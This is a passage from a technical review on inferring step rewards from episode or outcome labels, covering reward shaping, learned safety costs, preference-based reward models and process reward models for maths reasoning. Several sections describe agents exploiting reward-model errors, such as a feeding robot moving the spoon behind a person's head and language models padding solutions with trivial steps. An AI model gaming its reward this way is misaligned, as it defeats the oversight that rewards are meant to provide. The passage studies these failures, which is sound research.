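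Adding up rewards during training prevents errors of that size, but it doesn't guarantee good step rewards. On Timer and Moving, the plain instance LSTM predicted returns much better than the model that scores steps separately, but its step rewards were no better.

A high return error was still informative. Many Lunar Lander runs got stuck at a return error of about 2.1. These runs tended to predict more negative rewards, which the task never gives, and to offset them with positive rewards that were too high. Early and colleagues had already changed the output layer to discourage negative rewards, using knowledge that the returns alone don't provide. The Lunar Lander figures also average only the best five of ten runs, selected by step error, which can't be measured without the hidden rewards.

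### Agents trained on the inferred rewards

Early and colleagues then trained new agents on the step rewards from each LSTM model and measured the true rewards the agents earned. The agents also received the model's memory, because without it they couldn't tell whether they had the key.

Agents trained with the skip-connection model did best overall and came closest to agents trained on the true rewards. On Lunar Lander, agents learned to stand on the pad with all three models, though they took much longer with the embedding model. Only the skip-connection model's agents reliably learned to take off again and hover, which earned them around 200 points. Agents trained with the other two models almost never earned anything for hovering. One of those two models had the lowest return error, so choosing a model by return error would have selected one whose agents rarely learned the second part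 of the task.

Average step error would have been a better guide to the agents' behavior, but still not a very good one. The two instance models had step errors of 9.3 and 7.4, with standard errors of 3.1 and 1.0, yet their agents behaved completely differently. An average over all steps can be low even when there is a serious error in the one stage that an agent still has to learn.

More surprisingly, on Timer and Lunar Lander, agents trained with the skip-connection model earned more true reward than agents trained on the true rewards. To find out why, Early and colleagues examined the rewards their best Lunar Lander model gave at each position. The true reward is the same everywhere in the hover zone, but the model gave more for the upper half, where the craft is less likely to drop out of the bottom. It also gave small penalties near the edges of the world, where flying out ends the episode,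 and intermediate rewards on the way up from the pad. These step rewards were wrong, but they made the task easier to learn. The model's memory may also have helped, because agents may find it easier to use than the true hidden state. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### When wrong step rewards are harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to the rewards leave an agent's best policy (its rule for choosing actions) unchanged. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When an action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the new reward is

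$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls back, so the total change in return depends only on the potential at the start and end of the episode. If the potential is always zero at the end, the return of every episode from the same starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

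Suppose an agent takes three steps. The first leads to state A, the second to either B or C, and the third ends the episode. The potentials are 0 at the start, 0.4 at A, 0.7 at B, 0.9 at C and 0 at the end.

| Step | True reward via B | Shaped reward via B | True reward via C | Shaped reward via C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
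| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All the step rewards have changed, but the totals haven't, so an agent that maximises its total reward still goes through B. Such errors don't matter if the scores are used only to train that kind of agent on complete episodes, but they do matter to a person who reads the scores to find out which step went wrong, because the second step looks better via C (0.5) than via B (0.3). They also matter if the agent is trained to maximise the reward from only the first two steps, because C then leads by 0.9 to 0.7.

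The embedding model comes close to meeting the condition. Let $G_t$ be the true reward earned up to step $t$. Its error at that step is then

$$r'_t - r_t = (g'_t - G_t) - (g'_{t-1} - G_{t-1}),$$

which is a difference of potentials with $\gamma = 1$, if the state includes everything that has happened so far. The potential at the end of an episode is the error in the predicted return. So if the model predicted the return correctly for every episode an agent could possibly produce, its step rewards could be wildly wrong and the best policy would still be the same.

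The experiments fall short of this ideal. The return predictions contained errors even on test episodes that resembled the training data. The agents also used a discount factor of 0.99, so opposite errors at different times don't cancel exactly. An error of +71 followed 20 steps later by one of −71 leaves the agent with a bonus of about 13 points, in a task where the highest possible return is 50. Even when the best policy is unchanged, large swings in the rewards can make it harder to find, which fits the slow progress of the embedding model's agents.

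According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, an error in the rewards may make a worse policy look best unless it amounts to potential-based shaping or multiplies all the rewards by a positive number, or unless more is known about the task. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of hand-designed rewards to such errors. Suppose an agent gets 0.1 points whenever it moves from A to B and loses nothing when it moves back. Twenty laps then earn 2 points, more than it would get for reaching a goal worth 1. With potentials, the agent would lose 0.1 points on every return trip, so it would gain nothing by circling.

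The extra reward for hovering high above the landing pad isn't potential-based either, because the agent collects it again at every step. It is harmless only because the true reward is the same throughout the hover zone, so the agent loses no true reward by preferring the top of the zone.

Early and colleagues' best Key model also makes a more dangerous error. They wrote a test episode in which the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there. After a while, the model starts to reward it as if it had the key. They suspect that long stays without the key were rare in the training data, so the model learned to treat a long stay as a sign of having the key, just as a model can learn to treat ink as a sign of a tumour. An agent that found this error could skip the key and get a high learned reward but no true reward.

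*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

### Labels during the episode or only at the end

Labelling an episode at several points narrows down where something went wrong. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) studies this for safety limits. In its simulations, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and an episode breaks the limit when its total cost exceeds 25. At each checkpoint, the model is given only a label for whether the episode has broken the limit so far, not the costs or the limit itself. A violation can't be undone, so every later checkpoint has the same label, as happens after the first mistake in a chain of reasoning.

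The model assigns each step a factor $p_k$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors to get the probability that the limit is still unbroken:

$$P(\text{no violation by step } t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t} p_k.$$

The learned cost of a step is $-\log p_k$. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in one step, the factor $p_k$ is one third and the cost is about 1.1. The agent then learns to earn reward while keeping its total learned cost low.

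Low and colleagues show that the learned costs tend to peak near the step at which the total passes the limit, and they take this as evidence of localised credit. It is good evidence that the model detects when the limit was broken. But an episode that breaks the limit contains at least 26 unsafe steps, and each contributed equally. The model assigns little cost to the early ones because similar steps are also common in episodes that stay within the limit. It can therefore predict violations well and still miss many of the steps responsible. Low and colleagues accept this, describing the learned costs as useful substitutes for the hidden ones, not a recovery of them.

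To see how much the checkpoints matter, they varied the spacing between them while training agents with 1,000 labelled episodes. A separate test used 5,000 episodes labelled only at the end. The table shows the average true cost of the trained agents' episodes, which should stay at or below 25.

| Simulated robot | Every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps | End only (5,000 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
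| Ant | 16.3 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 50.8 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 24.5 | 26.3 | not reported |
| Walker2d | 22.6 | 29.6 | 28.0 | not reported |

Fewer checkpoints made no clear difference for Ant, although it earned more reward. Hopper and Walker2d exceeded the cost limit when checkpoints were 100 steps apart, and Walker2d's reward fell from 1,657 to 1,380. With end labels only, HalfCheetah averaged twice the permitted cost, with a standard deviation of about 50, so the runs must have differed widely.

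The last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because the end-only test used five times as many episodes but up to ten times fewer labels. A 1,000-step episode with a checkpoint every 20 steps has 50 labels, while an episode labelled only at the end has one. Low and colleagues report how the agents performed with sparser labels, but not how accurate the step costs were. They suggest that sparser labels make it harder to separate steps that cause a violation from steps that happen to occur around the same time as it. This is plausible, but these results don't test it directly.

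A label can also cover just part of an episode. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* argues that many real rewards belong to a sequence of actions, such as completing one task while driving, rather than to a single action or the final outcome. Such rewards split an episode into several smaller bags, but they don't determine how to divide the credit within each bag.

### Agents that exploit the errors

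*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that agents seek out wrong step rewards. Each label records which of two episodes is better. The model adds up its step rewards for each episode and uses the difference between the totals to calculate the probability that each episode is preferred. The labels therefore still apply to whole bags, although they contain less information than returns.

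The experiments used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. One agent learned from rewards supplied by a model trained on 52,326 comparisons, and a second agent learned from the true rewards. The table shows each agent's score under both the learned and the true reward functions.

| Task | Test accuracy on comparisons | Learned reward, agent trained on it | Learned reward, agent trained on true reward | True reward, agent trained on learned reward | True reward, agent trained on it |
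|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

Agents trained on the learned rewards had success rates of 10% at reaching, 60% at feeding and 1% at scratching, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for agents trained on the true rewards. Poor training does not explain the gap, because the agents trained on the learned rewards scored higher than the others by the learned reward, though far lower by the true one.

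In the feeding task, almost all the training episodes brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a decrease in the signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a decrease in the absolute distance. If the signed distance is positive in front of the face, both distances fall from, say, 10 to 0 as the spoon approaches. Past the mouth, the signed distance keeps falling, to −10, so the model gives even more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

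In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The weight had little effect at the speeds in the data, but the agent could move much faster. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the agent. This couldn't fix the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the distance to the mouth, which the model needs.

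*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for shortcuts that a reward model learns. It also describes a related failure in agents trained on a correct reward. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right rather than to get the coin. Accurate step rewards would therefore remove one source of error, but not all.

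Higher accuracy on old episodes didn't reliably lead to better behaviour. Tien and colleagues found that some models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than models trained on less data with 98.5%. They also compared the learned rewards with the true ones using EPIC, a distance between reward functions. Models trained on noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than models trained on clean preferences on the training episodes, but further from it on the episodes that the agents went on to produce. So even a comparison with the true step rewards can make the wrong model look better if it uses only old episodes.

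One possible remedy is to penalise an agent for straying from the training data. When Tien and colleagues tried this, the agent exploited the penalty too, and its performance got worse. Low and colleagues instead keep labelling episodes that the agent produces and retrain the model on them, choosing the episodes whose predicted total cost is most uncertain. With 1,000 labelled episodes, Hopper's average cost was 18.0 with this method and 31.1 when episodes were chosen at random, against a limit of 25. On most of the other 11 tasks, random choice also kept the cost within the limit.

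## Step scores learned from final-answer correctness

Early and colleagues knew the true step rewards because they had programmed the tasks. When a language model solves a maths problem, a program can check the final answer, but someone has to read the steps to find the wrong ones. Jia and colleagues therefore trained PRMs on final-answer correctness alone and tested them on solutions in which people had marked the first mistake.

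### Why the last prefix is enough

In their mapping, each prefix of a solution is an instance, and it is positive if it contains an error. One example is a four-step solution that counts the ways to seat 14 debaters in a row with each country's delegates together. The first two steps are right, but the third gives 6 × 518,400 as 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400, so the prefix labels are 0, 0, 1, 1. The trained model gave these prefixes error scores of 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99, which correctly locate the mistake at the third step.

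A language model processes the solution once from left to right, and a small classifier turns the model's internal state at the end of each step into a score, which is a probability of error. A prefix gets the same score whatever follows it, so the design meets Jang and Kwon's condition that an instance's score must not depend on the rest of the bag.

Prefixes are unusual instances because each one contains all the earlier ones, whereas the patches on a slide are separate pieces of tissue. The last prefix is the whole solution, so it is positive exactly when the bag is. A model can therefore predict every bag label from the last prefix without learning anything about the others.

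Earlier methods avoid this problem but have others. Some add up or average the step scores, so training on a failed solution pushes down the scores of all its steps equally, including the correct ones. Others use Monte Carlo estimates, which score a step by generating several continuations from it and taking the share that reach the right answer. On a hard problem, a correct first step may lead to the right answer only 20% of the time, so it gets a low score. Such a score is a useful forecast of success, but it doesn't measure whether the step is correct.

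### The collapse under max pooling

Jia and colleagues first tried max pooling, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on Math-Shepherd, a set of 445,000 solutions. The model's error scores, averaged over 1,024 wrong solutions, stayed near zero at all the early positions and rose sharply at the final step. During training, its ability to locate errors first improved and then collapsed as it turned into an outcome reward model.

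The loss did not penalize this. Suppose a five-step solution first goes wrong at step three. The true prefix labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and a model that flags only the last prefix gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The maximum is 1 in both cases. Max pooling also corrects only one score, which will usually belong to the last prefix because that prefix contains the most evidence.

Softmax-weighted-sum pooling, which Jia and colleagues used instead, gives every prefix some weight. At a temperature of 1, the true labels give a bag prediction of 0.80 and scores that flag only the last prefix give 0.40, so the model can lower its loss by finding the earlier errors. At a temperature of 0.1, both predictions exceed 0.999, so finding those errors barely lowers the loss. Jia and colleagues expect attention pooling to be prone to a similar collapse, because a model could put all its attention on the last prefix.

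### Finding the first wrong step

Their main test is ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 solutions with the first error marked by hand. About 400 are for grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, and about 1,000 each are for harder problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Various language models wrote the solutions, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*.

For each solution, the model under test must name the first wrong step or conclude that there is no error. Let $A_{\text{err}}$ be its accuracy on flawed solutions and $A_{\text{corr}}$ its accuracy on correct ones. The benchmark's F1 is their harmonic mean,

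$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{err}}\,A_{\text{corr}}}{A_{\text{err}} + A_{\text{corr}}}.$$

This score differs from the F1 used for tumour patches, which combines precision and recall. A model that accepts every solution scores 0, and one that locates 30% of first errors and accepts 90% of correct solutions scores 45. A model gets no credit for flagging a step next to the first error.

A language model can attempt the task without further training if prompted to check the solution. When prompted this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepts all the correct GSM8K solutions but locates the first error in only 15.5% of the incorrect ones, for an F1 of 26.8.

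### Results with final-answer labels

Jia and colleagues compared their method, learnable credit assignment (LCA), with five others, using the 7B maths model and a 3B general model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. ImplicitPRM adds up step scores. MathShepherd, SCAN and OmegaPRM train on Monte Carlo labels. PQM learns to rank steps, using an estimate of where the first error is.

The last column of the table shows how well the 7B PRMs pick whole solutions. Three language models each wrote 8, 32 or 64 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the PRM chose one solution per problem. The figure is the average share of chosen solutions with the right answer.

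| Method | ProcessBench F1, 7B | ProcessBench F1, 3B | Right answers among chosen solutions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | 40.2 | 37.6 | 55.2 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 30.2 | 52.0 |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 30.9 | 49.6 |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 25.3 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 25.9 | 54.2 |
| MathShepherd | 27.8 | 21.8 | 53.8 |

LCA came first on all three measures. Among the other methods, SCAN and MathShepherd were the worst at locating errors with the 7B model but the best at choosing solutions. ImplicitPRM and OmegaPRM were worse at choosing solutions than a majority vote over the answers, which scored 50.2. As with slides and patches, a developer who picked a PRM by its results on whole solutions could easily end up with one that locates errors badly.

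LCA's lead with the 7B model is narrow and comes entirely from the two easier problem sets. PQM did better on the two harder sets, scoring 28.5 on OlympiadBench and 24.5 on Omni-MATH, against 26.2 and 19.9 for LCA. Jia and colleagues also report a single figure for each model, with no measure of variation between training runs. LCA's lead with the 3B model is much larger. The comparison leaves out *FreePRM* (2025), which trained the same 7B model on the same solutions without step labels, so LCA ranks first only among the methods tested.

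The averages also hide how the 7B model gets its scores:

| Problem set | First errors located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.2% | 91.7% | 65.7 |
| MATH | 33.4% | 90.6% | 48.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.4% | 86.1% | 26.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 11.3% | 84.6% | 19.9 |

On Omni-MATH, the model locates the first error in only 11.3% of flawed solutions. The benchmark counts accepting a flawed solution and flagging the wrong step as the same failure, so these figures don't show which is more common. The model might do better if someone who already knew that the answer was wrong forced it to name a step.

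Part of the decline is probably due to unfamiliar problems, since Math-Shepherd covers only GSM8K and MATH. The threshold also matters. At the shared threshold of 0.5, the 7B model flags less than the 3B model, so its lower score may not mean that it is worse at assessing the solutions. On Omni-MATH, the 3B model located 20.7% of the first errors but accepted only 50.6% of the correct solutions, which gave it an F1 of 29.4, compared with 19.9 for the 7B model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, also scored higher than LCA's 7B model on Omni-MATH, reaching 27.4 when it was only prompted to look for errors.

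### Cleaner bag labels

Final-answer correctness is an imperfect label for whether a solution contains an error. To avoid this problem, Jia and colleagues ran a separate experiment on PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people had marked the first error. They labelled a solution positive if it contained any error and then discarded the error positions. The bag labels therefore followed the standard assumption exactly, but people had to read the steps to produce them.

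LCA was also trained on 30,000 of these solutions, half of them flawed, using a different base model, Qwen3-4B. It reached an average F1 of 64.3, with 78.1 on GSM8K and 52.8 on Omni-MATH. Jia and colleagues report that this closely matched a model trained on the step labels themselves, and that LCA beat instance, embedding, attention and conjunctive pooling. Conjunctive pooling had done best in Jang and Kwon's comparison, but here the data satisfy the standard assumption, and LCA builds that assumption in.

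The base model, the training solutions and the temperature also changed, so the rise from 40.2 to 64.3 cannot all be attributed to cleaner labels. The experiment does show that bag labels can be nearly as good as step labels under favourable conditions. In the same set-up, treating the pooling weights as constants during updates raised the average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

Jia and colleagues then put some of the noise back. They replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones but kept the label "correct":

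| Correct solutions replaced | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.1 | 52.8 | 64.3 |
| 5% | 72.8 | 52.8 | 62.4 |
| 10% | 76.4 | 50.3 | 62.4 |
| 15% | 74.6 | 52.0 | 62.8 |
| 20% | 73.8 | 52.4 | 62.0 |

The average fell by only 2.3 points at the highest noise level. On GSM8K, the model trained with 10% noise scored 3.6 points higher than the one trained with 5%, so gaps of that size on one problem set may be due to chance.

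A further experiment used MMLU-Pro-CoT, which contains reasoning about 14 subjects, including physics, law and psychology. The bag labels again came from step labels. LCA scored 46.0 on about 8,400 test solutions, compared with 49.5 for a model trained on every step label. LCA's errors were the reverse of those on Omni-MATH. It located 75.6% of first errors but accepted only 33.1% of error-free solutions, wrongly flagging a step in the rest. The step-supervised model accepted only 36.4%, which suggests that most of these false alarms don't come from the missing step labels.

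### Choosing the temperature

LCA trains without step labels, but Jia and colleagues needed them to set its temperature. They tried 20 values between 0.1 and 2.0 and kept the one with the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. They explain that they couldn't have chosen the temperature using held-out solutions with only outcome labels. Similarly, a developer who picks a model for its slide predictions can't use those predictions to determine which model gives the best instance scores.

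PQM, ImplicitPRM and OmegaPRM also had their thresholds tuned on the MATH part, so the tuning doesn't make the comparison unfair. But it means the MATH scores are no longer a held-out test. Without them, LCA's lead over PQM with the 7B model falls from 2.1 points to 1.0, while its lead over ImplicitPRM with the 3B model stays above 6 points.

The best temperature was 1.0 for the final-answer labels, 0.2 for PRM800K and 0.03 for MMLU-Pro-CoT. The outcome labels alone would not have been enough to choose these values. Even within one training set, no temperature suited every problem set. Raising it lowered the GSM8K score and raised the scores on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, where errors are more common. To choose a temperature, a developer would need step labels on problems like those the PRM will score. ProcessBench's MATH part has about 1,000 annotated solutions. A set of that size is affordable,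 but it still requires step annotation.

A temperature of 1 also weakens the principle behind the method. A prefix with a score of 1 then gets only 2.7 times the weight of one with a score of 0, so the pooling is closer to an average than to a maximum. As in the earlier example of one positive instance among ten, training then raises the scores of negative instances too, which here are the early, correct prefixes. The scores may therefore be partly forecasts of failure, a criticism Jia and colleagues make of Monte Carlo labels. They acknowledge that high temperatures risk causing false alarms on correct prefixes of wrong solutions.

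### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that language models sometimes reach correct answers through such errors, which puts flawed solutions among the negative bags. They present the noise experiment as evidence that LCA can tolerate these mislabeled bags.

That experiment suggests that models can tolerate random label noise. At the 20% level, about 3,000 flawed solutions were labelled "correct" and 15,000 were labelled "wrong". If Jia and colleagues drew the replacements without regard to the type of mistake, about five in six solutions with each type were still labelled "wrong", so the model could learn to recognise it.

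Natural label errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Some kinds of bad reasoning rarely change the answer, such as an unproved claim that happens to be true or a pattern checked on three cases and then assumed. If 1,000 training solutions contain such a step and 900 reach the right answer, 90% of them are labeled correct despite the flawed step. A model that fits these labels will give the step a low error score, and more training data of the same kind will only reinforce that score. The noise experiment doesn't test this case. As with the ink dot, the model learns the wrong rule by fitting the labels.

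Someone who only wants right answers loses little if the PRM ignores gaps in the argument that don't affect the answer. But these gaps are the most important errors to find in proofs, or when checking whether a model's stated reasoning is sound.

Corrected mistakes also break the bag rule. If step two of a solution contains an error and step three corrects it, the prefix labels might be 0, 1, 0, 0. The final answer is right, so the bag is negative even though it contains a positive instance. This pattern also violates the assumption that once a prefix is erroneous, all longer prefixes are too. Jia and colleagues excluded such solutions from their main analysis.

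For these cases, Jia and colleagues propose treating the reasoning as a graph of claims, in which each link shows that one claim follows from another. Claims withdrawn during the solution are removed from the graph, and the remaining claims are written out as an ordinary solution and scored. A drop in the error score suggests that the latest step has fixed an error. The idea is sensible, but they present it only as a conceptual extension. It would also need a reliable way to identify withdrawn claims, because misidentifying them would lead the PRM to score the wrong text.

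### How far back an outcome can reach

Bag labels may fit several sets of step scores, and long solutions add a statistical problem. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that the outcome of a long process can contain very little information about an early step.

Consider a solution of $H$ steps and two hypotheses, that step $t$ is sound or that it is wrong. Emadi measures how far apart the hypotheses are just after step $t$ by the chi-squared divergence $\Delta^2$, which is zero if they lead to identical distributions of states. Each later step preserves at most a share $\eta$ of this divergence, with $\eta < 1$. After the remaining $H-t$ steps, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is left in the outcome. To tell the hypotheses apart with a total error probability of at most $\epsilon$, a test then needs at least

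$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

independent outcomes, provided that $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2 \le 1$. Solving for the distance gives the critical horizon,

$$H - t \le \frac{\ln\left(n\Delta^2/(1-\epsilon)^2\right)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

With a million outcomes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the horizon is about 110 steps if $\eta = 0.9$ and about 32 if $\eta = 0.7$. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps if $\eta = 0.9$ and fewer than two if $\eta = 0.7$.

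The same thing happens under the rule that any error spoils the solution. Suppose 50 steps remain and each has a 10% chance of introducing a mistake. A solution that is sound so far then succeeds 0.5% of the time and one that already contains an error never does, so their outcomes are almost identical. With a 1% chance of error per step, the sound solution succeeds 61% of the time, and a handful of outcomes is enough to tell the two apart. An early step is therefore hard to judge mainly when a later error is likely anyway.

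The bound's assumptions limit how it applies to a PRM. The most important is that the test uses only right-or-wrong outcomes, whereas a PRM also takes the steps as input. If it has learned from failures near the end of solutions that 6 × 7 = 48 is a mistake, it can detect the same mistake a hundred steps before the end. Emadi's hypotheses also differ at a single step, whereas one type of mistake can occur at many positions in a real training set. And a pretrained language model has learned a good deal of arithmetic before it is trained on any outcomes. The bound applies more directly to an early choice that is not visibly right or wrong, such as which of two proof strategies to try first.

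The remaining assumptions are that the next state depends only on the current one, which can always be arranged by including enough of the history in the state, and that every step blurs the difference between the hypotheses. Emadi has not measured $\eta$ for a language model. The experiments on the horizon used artificial chains with ten states, 1,000 outcomes per hypothesis and a known $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.7$, the predicted horizon was about 26 steps, and accuracy fell from 89% one step before the outcome to chance about 23 steps before it.

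Emadi describes steps within the horizon as ones that can be evaluated from outcomes, but the theorem gives only a necessary condition, so a step within the horizon can still be impossible to judge. The last-prefix collapse shows another way that judging such a step can fail. When Jia and colleagues switched from max pooling to LCA, keeping the same solutions and base model, the model went from missing early errors to locating many of them. The data already contained the information needed to find those errors, but training with max pooling had not used it.

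One of Emadi's other results bears on Monte Carlo labels. If $W$ continuations have outcomes with correlation $\rho$, they are worth only

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. On GSM8K problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 and found that 16 continuations were worth 2.2. However, if a model samples each continuation independently from the same prefix, the outcomes are independent given that prefix, and more of them do give a better estimate of its chance of success. The measured correlation probably arises because some problems are easier than others. It limits what extra continuations reveal about problems in general, but not what they reveal about a particular step.

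Not all the theory favours step labels. Emadi cites a 2025 proof by Z. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie that outcome labels and step labels need similar amounts of data, up to polynomial factors, if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. Emadi replies that the required coverage grows exponentially in long chains where each step may fail. Both results can hold, and which one applies to a given PRM depends on how long the solutions it scores are and how often steps fail.

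Checking intermediate steps is the remedy for solutions beyond the horizon. If all steps blur the signal equally, $m$ evenly spaced checks in an $H$-step solution reduce the longest distance to the next check to $\lceil H/(m+1) \rceil$, and no other placement does better in the worst case. A single check in the middle of a 50-step solution cuts that distance from 50 steps to 25. Low and colleagues sought the same benefit by labelling episodes at several points.

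### Other results from 2026

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports an average ProcessBench F1 of 44.9 for an 8B model trained on outcome labels, somewhat higher than LCA's 40.2. The model scores a step by the change in its output since the end of the previous step, much as Early and colleagues derived step rewards from their embedding model. Its F1 ranged from 68.9 on GSM8K to 28.3 on Omni-MATH, the same steep decline on harder problems. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the base models and training data differ and this model's threshold was tuned on GSM8K. The same design trained on another dataset, Skywork, averaged only 23.7, so the choice of training data mattered far more than the choice among the top methods in Jia and colleagues' comparison.

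Monte Carlo labels did about as badly in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) as they did for Jia and colleagues. A PRM trained on them averaged 27.7, against 36.6 for one trained on PAV rewards, which measure how much a step changes the chance of success. This fits the objection to scoring steps by the chance of success alone. That method gives a correct step on a hard problem a low score, even though the step doesn't lower the chance of success.

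*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench. Its best overall result came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had large-scale step supervision, while a PRM trained on estimated step labels had a very low F1. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that LCA still lags behind PRMs trained on human step labels. The exception is PRM800K, where LCA nearly tied with them, but the bag labels there came from people who had read the steps.

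### Using the scores as rewards

These F1 scores don't measure what happens when a language model trains on the step scores, and Jia and colleagues did not test this. They call the use of PRMs in reinforcement learning an open problem because the model being trained may learn to exploit errors in the reward, as the simulated robots did in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

How training combines the step scores affects which errors a model can exploit. If the model is rewarded for the sum of its step scores, it can gain by padding its solution with trivial steps that look sound. Twenty such steps scored 0.9 each add 18 points without bringing the answer any closer. Summing also hides failures. In Emadi's example, each step of a 100-step process has a 99% chance of being right. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all of them are is only 37%.

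Jia and colleagues cite *Stop Summation*, a 2026 paper by Cheng and colleagues, which found that rewarding a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores substantially reduced this kind of exploitation. Padding a solution doesn't raise its reward under that rule, but a single step wrongly flagged as an error can ruin the reward for a correct solution. LCA's 7B model wrongly flagged about 15% of the correct solutions on Omni-MATH.

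Another option is to reward each step by how much it lowers the error score. As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up, and so do any errors in them. Without discounting, the best policy therefore depends on the score of the complete solution, which an outcome reward model could provide just as well. The step scores could still speed up learning, but only if they are accurate enough to favour the right steps.

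The mistakes that LCA misses are more dangerous than its false alarms. If it overlooks a type of error that doesn't change the final answer, neither the step scores nor a check of the answer penalizes that error. Training could then make such errors more common without lowering the PRM's scores.

Jia and colleagues suggest retraining the PRM alongside the model whose solutions it scores. LCA suits this because each new solution needs only its final answer checked, not a new set of Monte Carlo continuations. Such a loop, like the one Low and colleagues used, can correct a PRM that overrates steps leading to wrong answers, but not one that overrates bad reasoning that reaches right answers, because those solutions would still be labelled correct.
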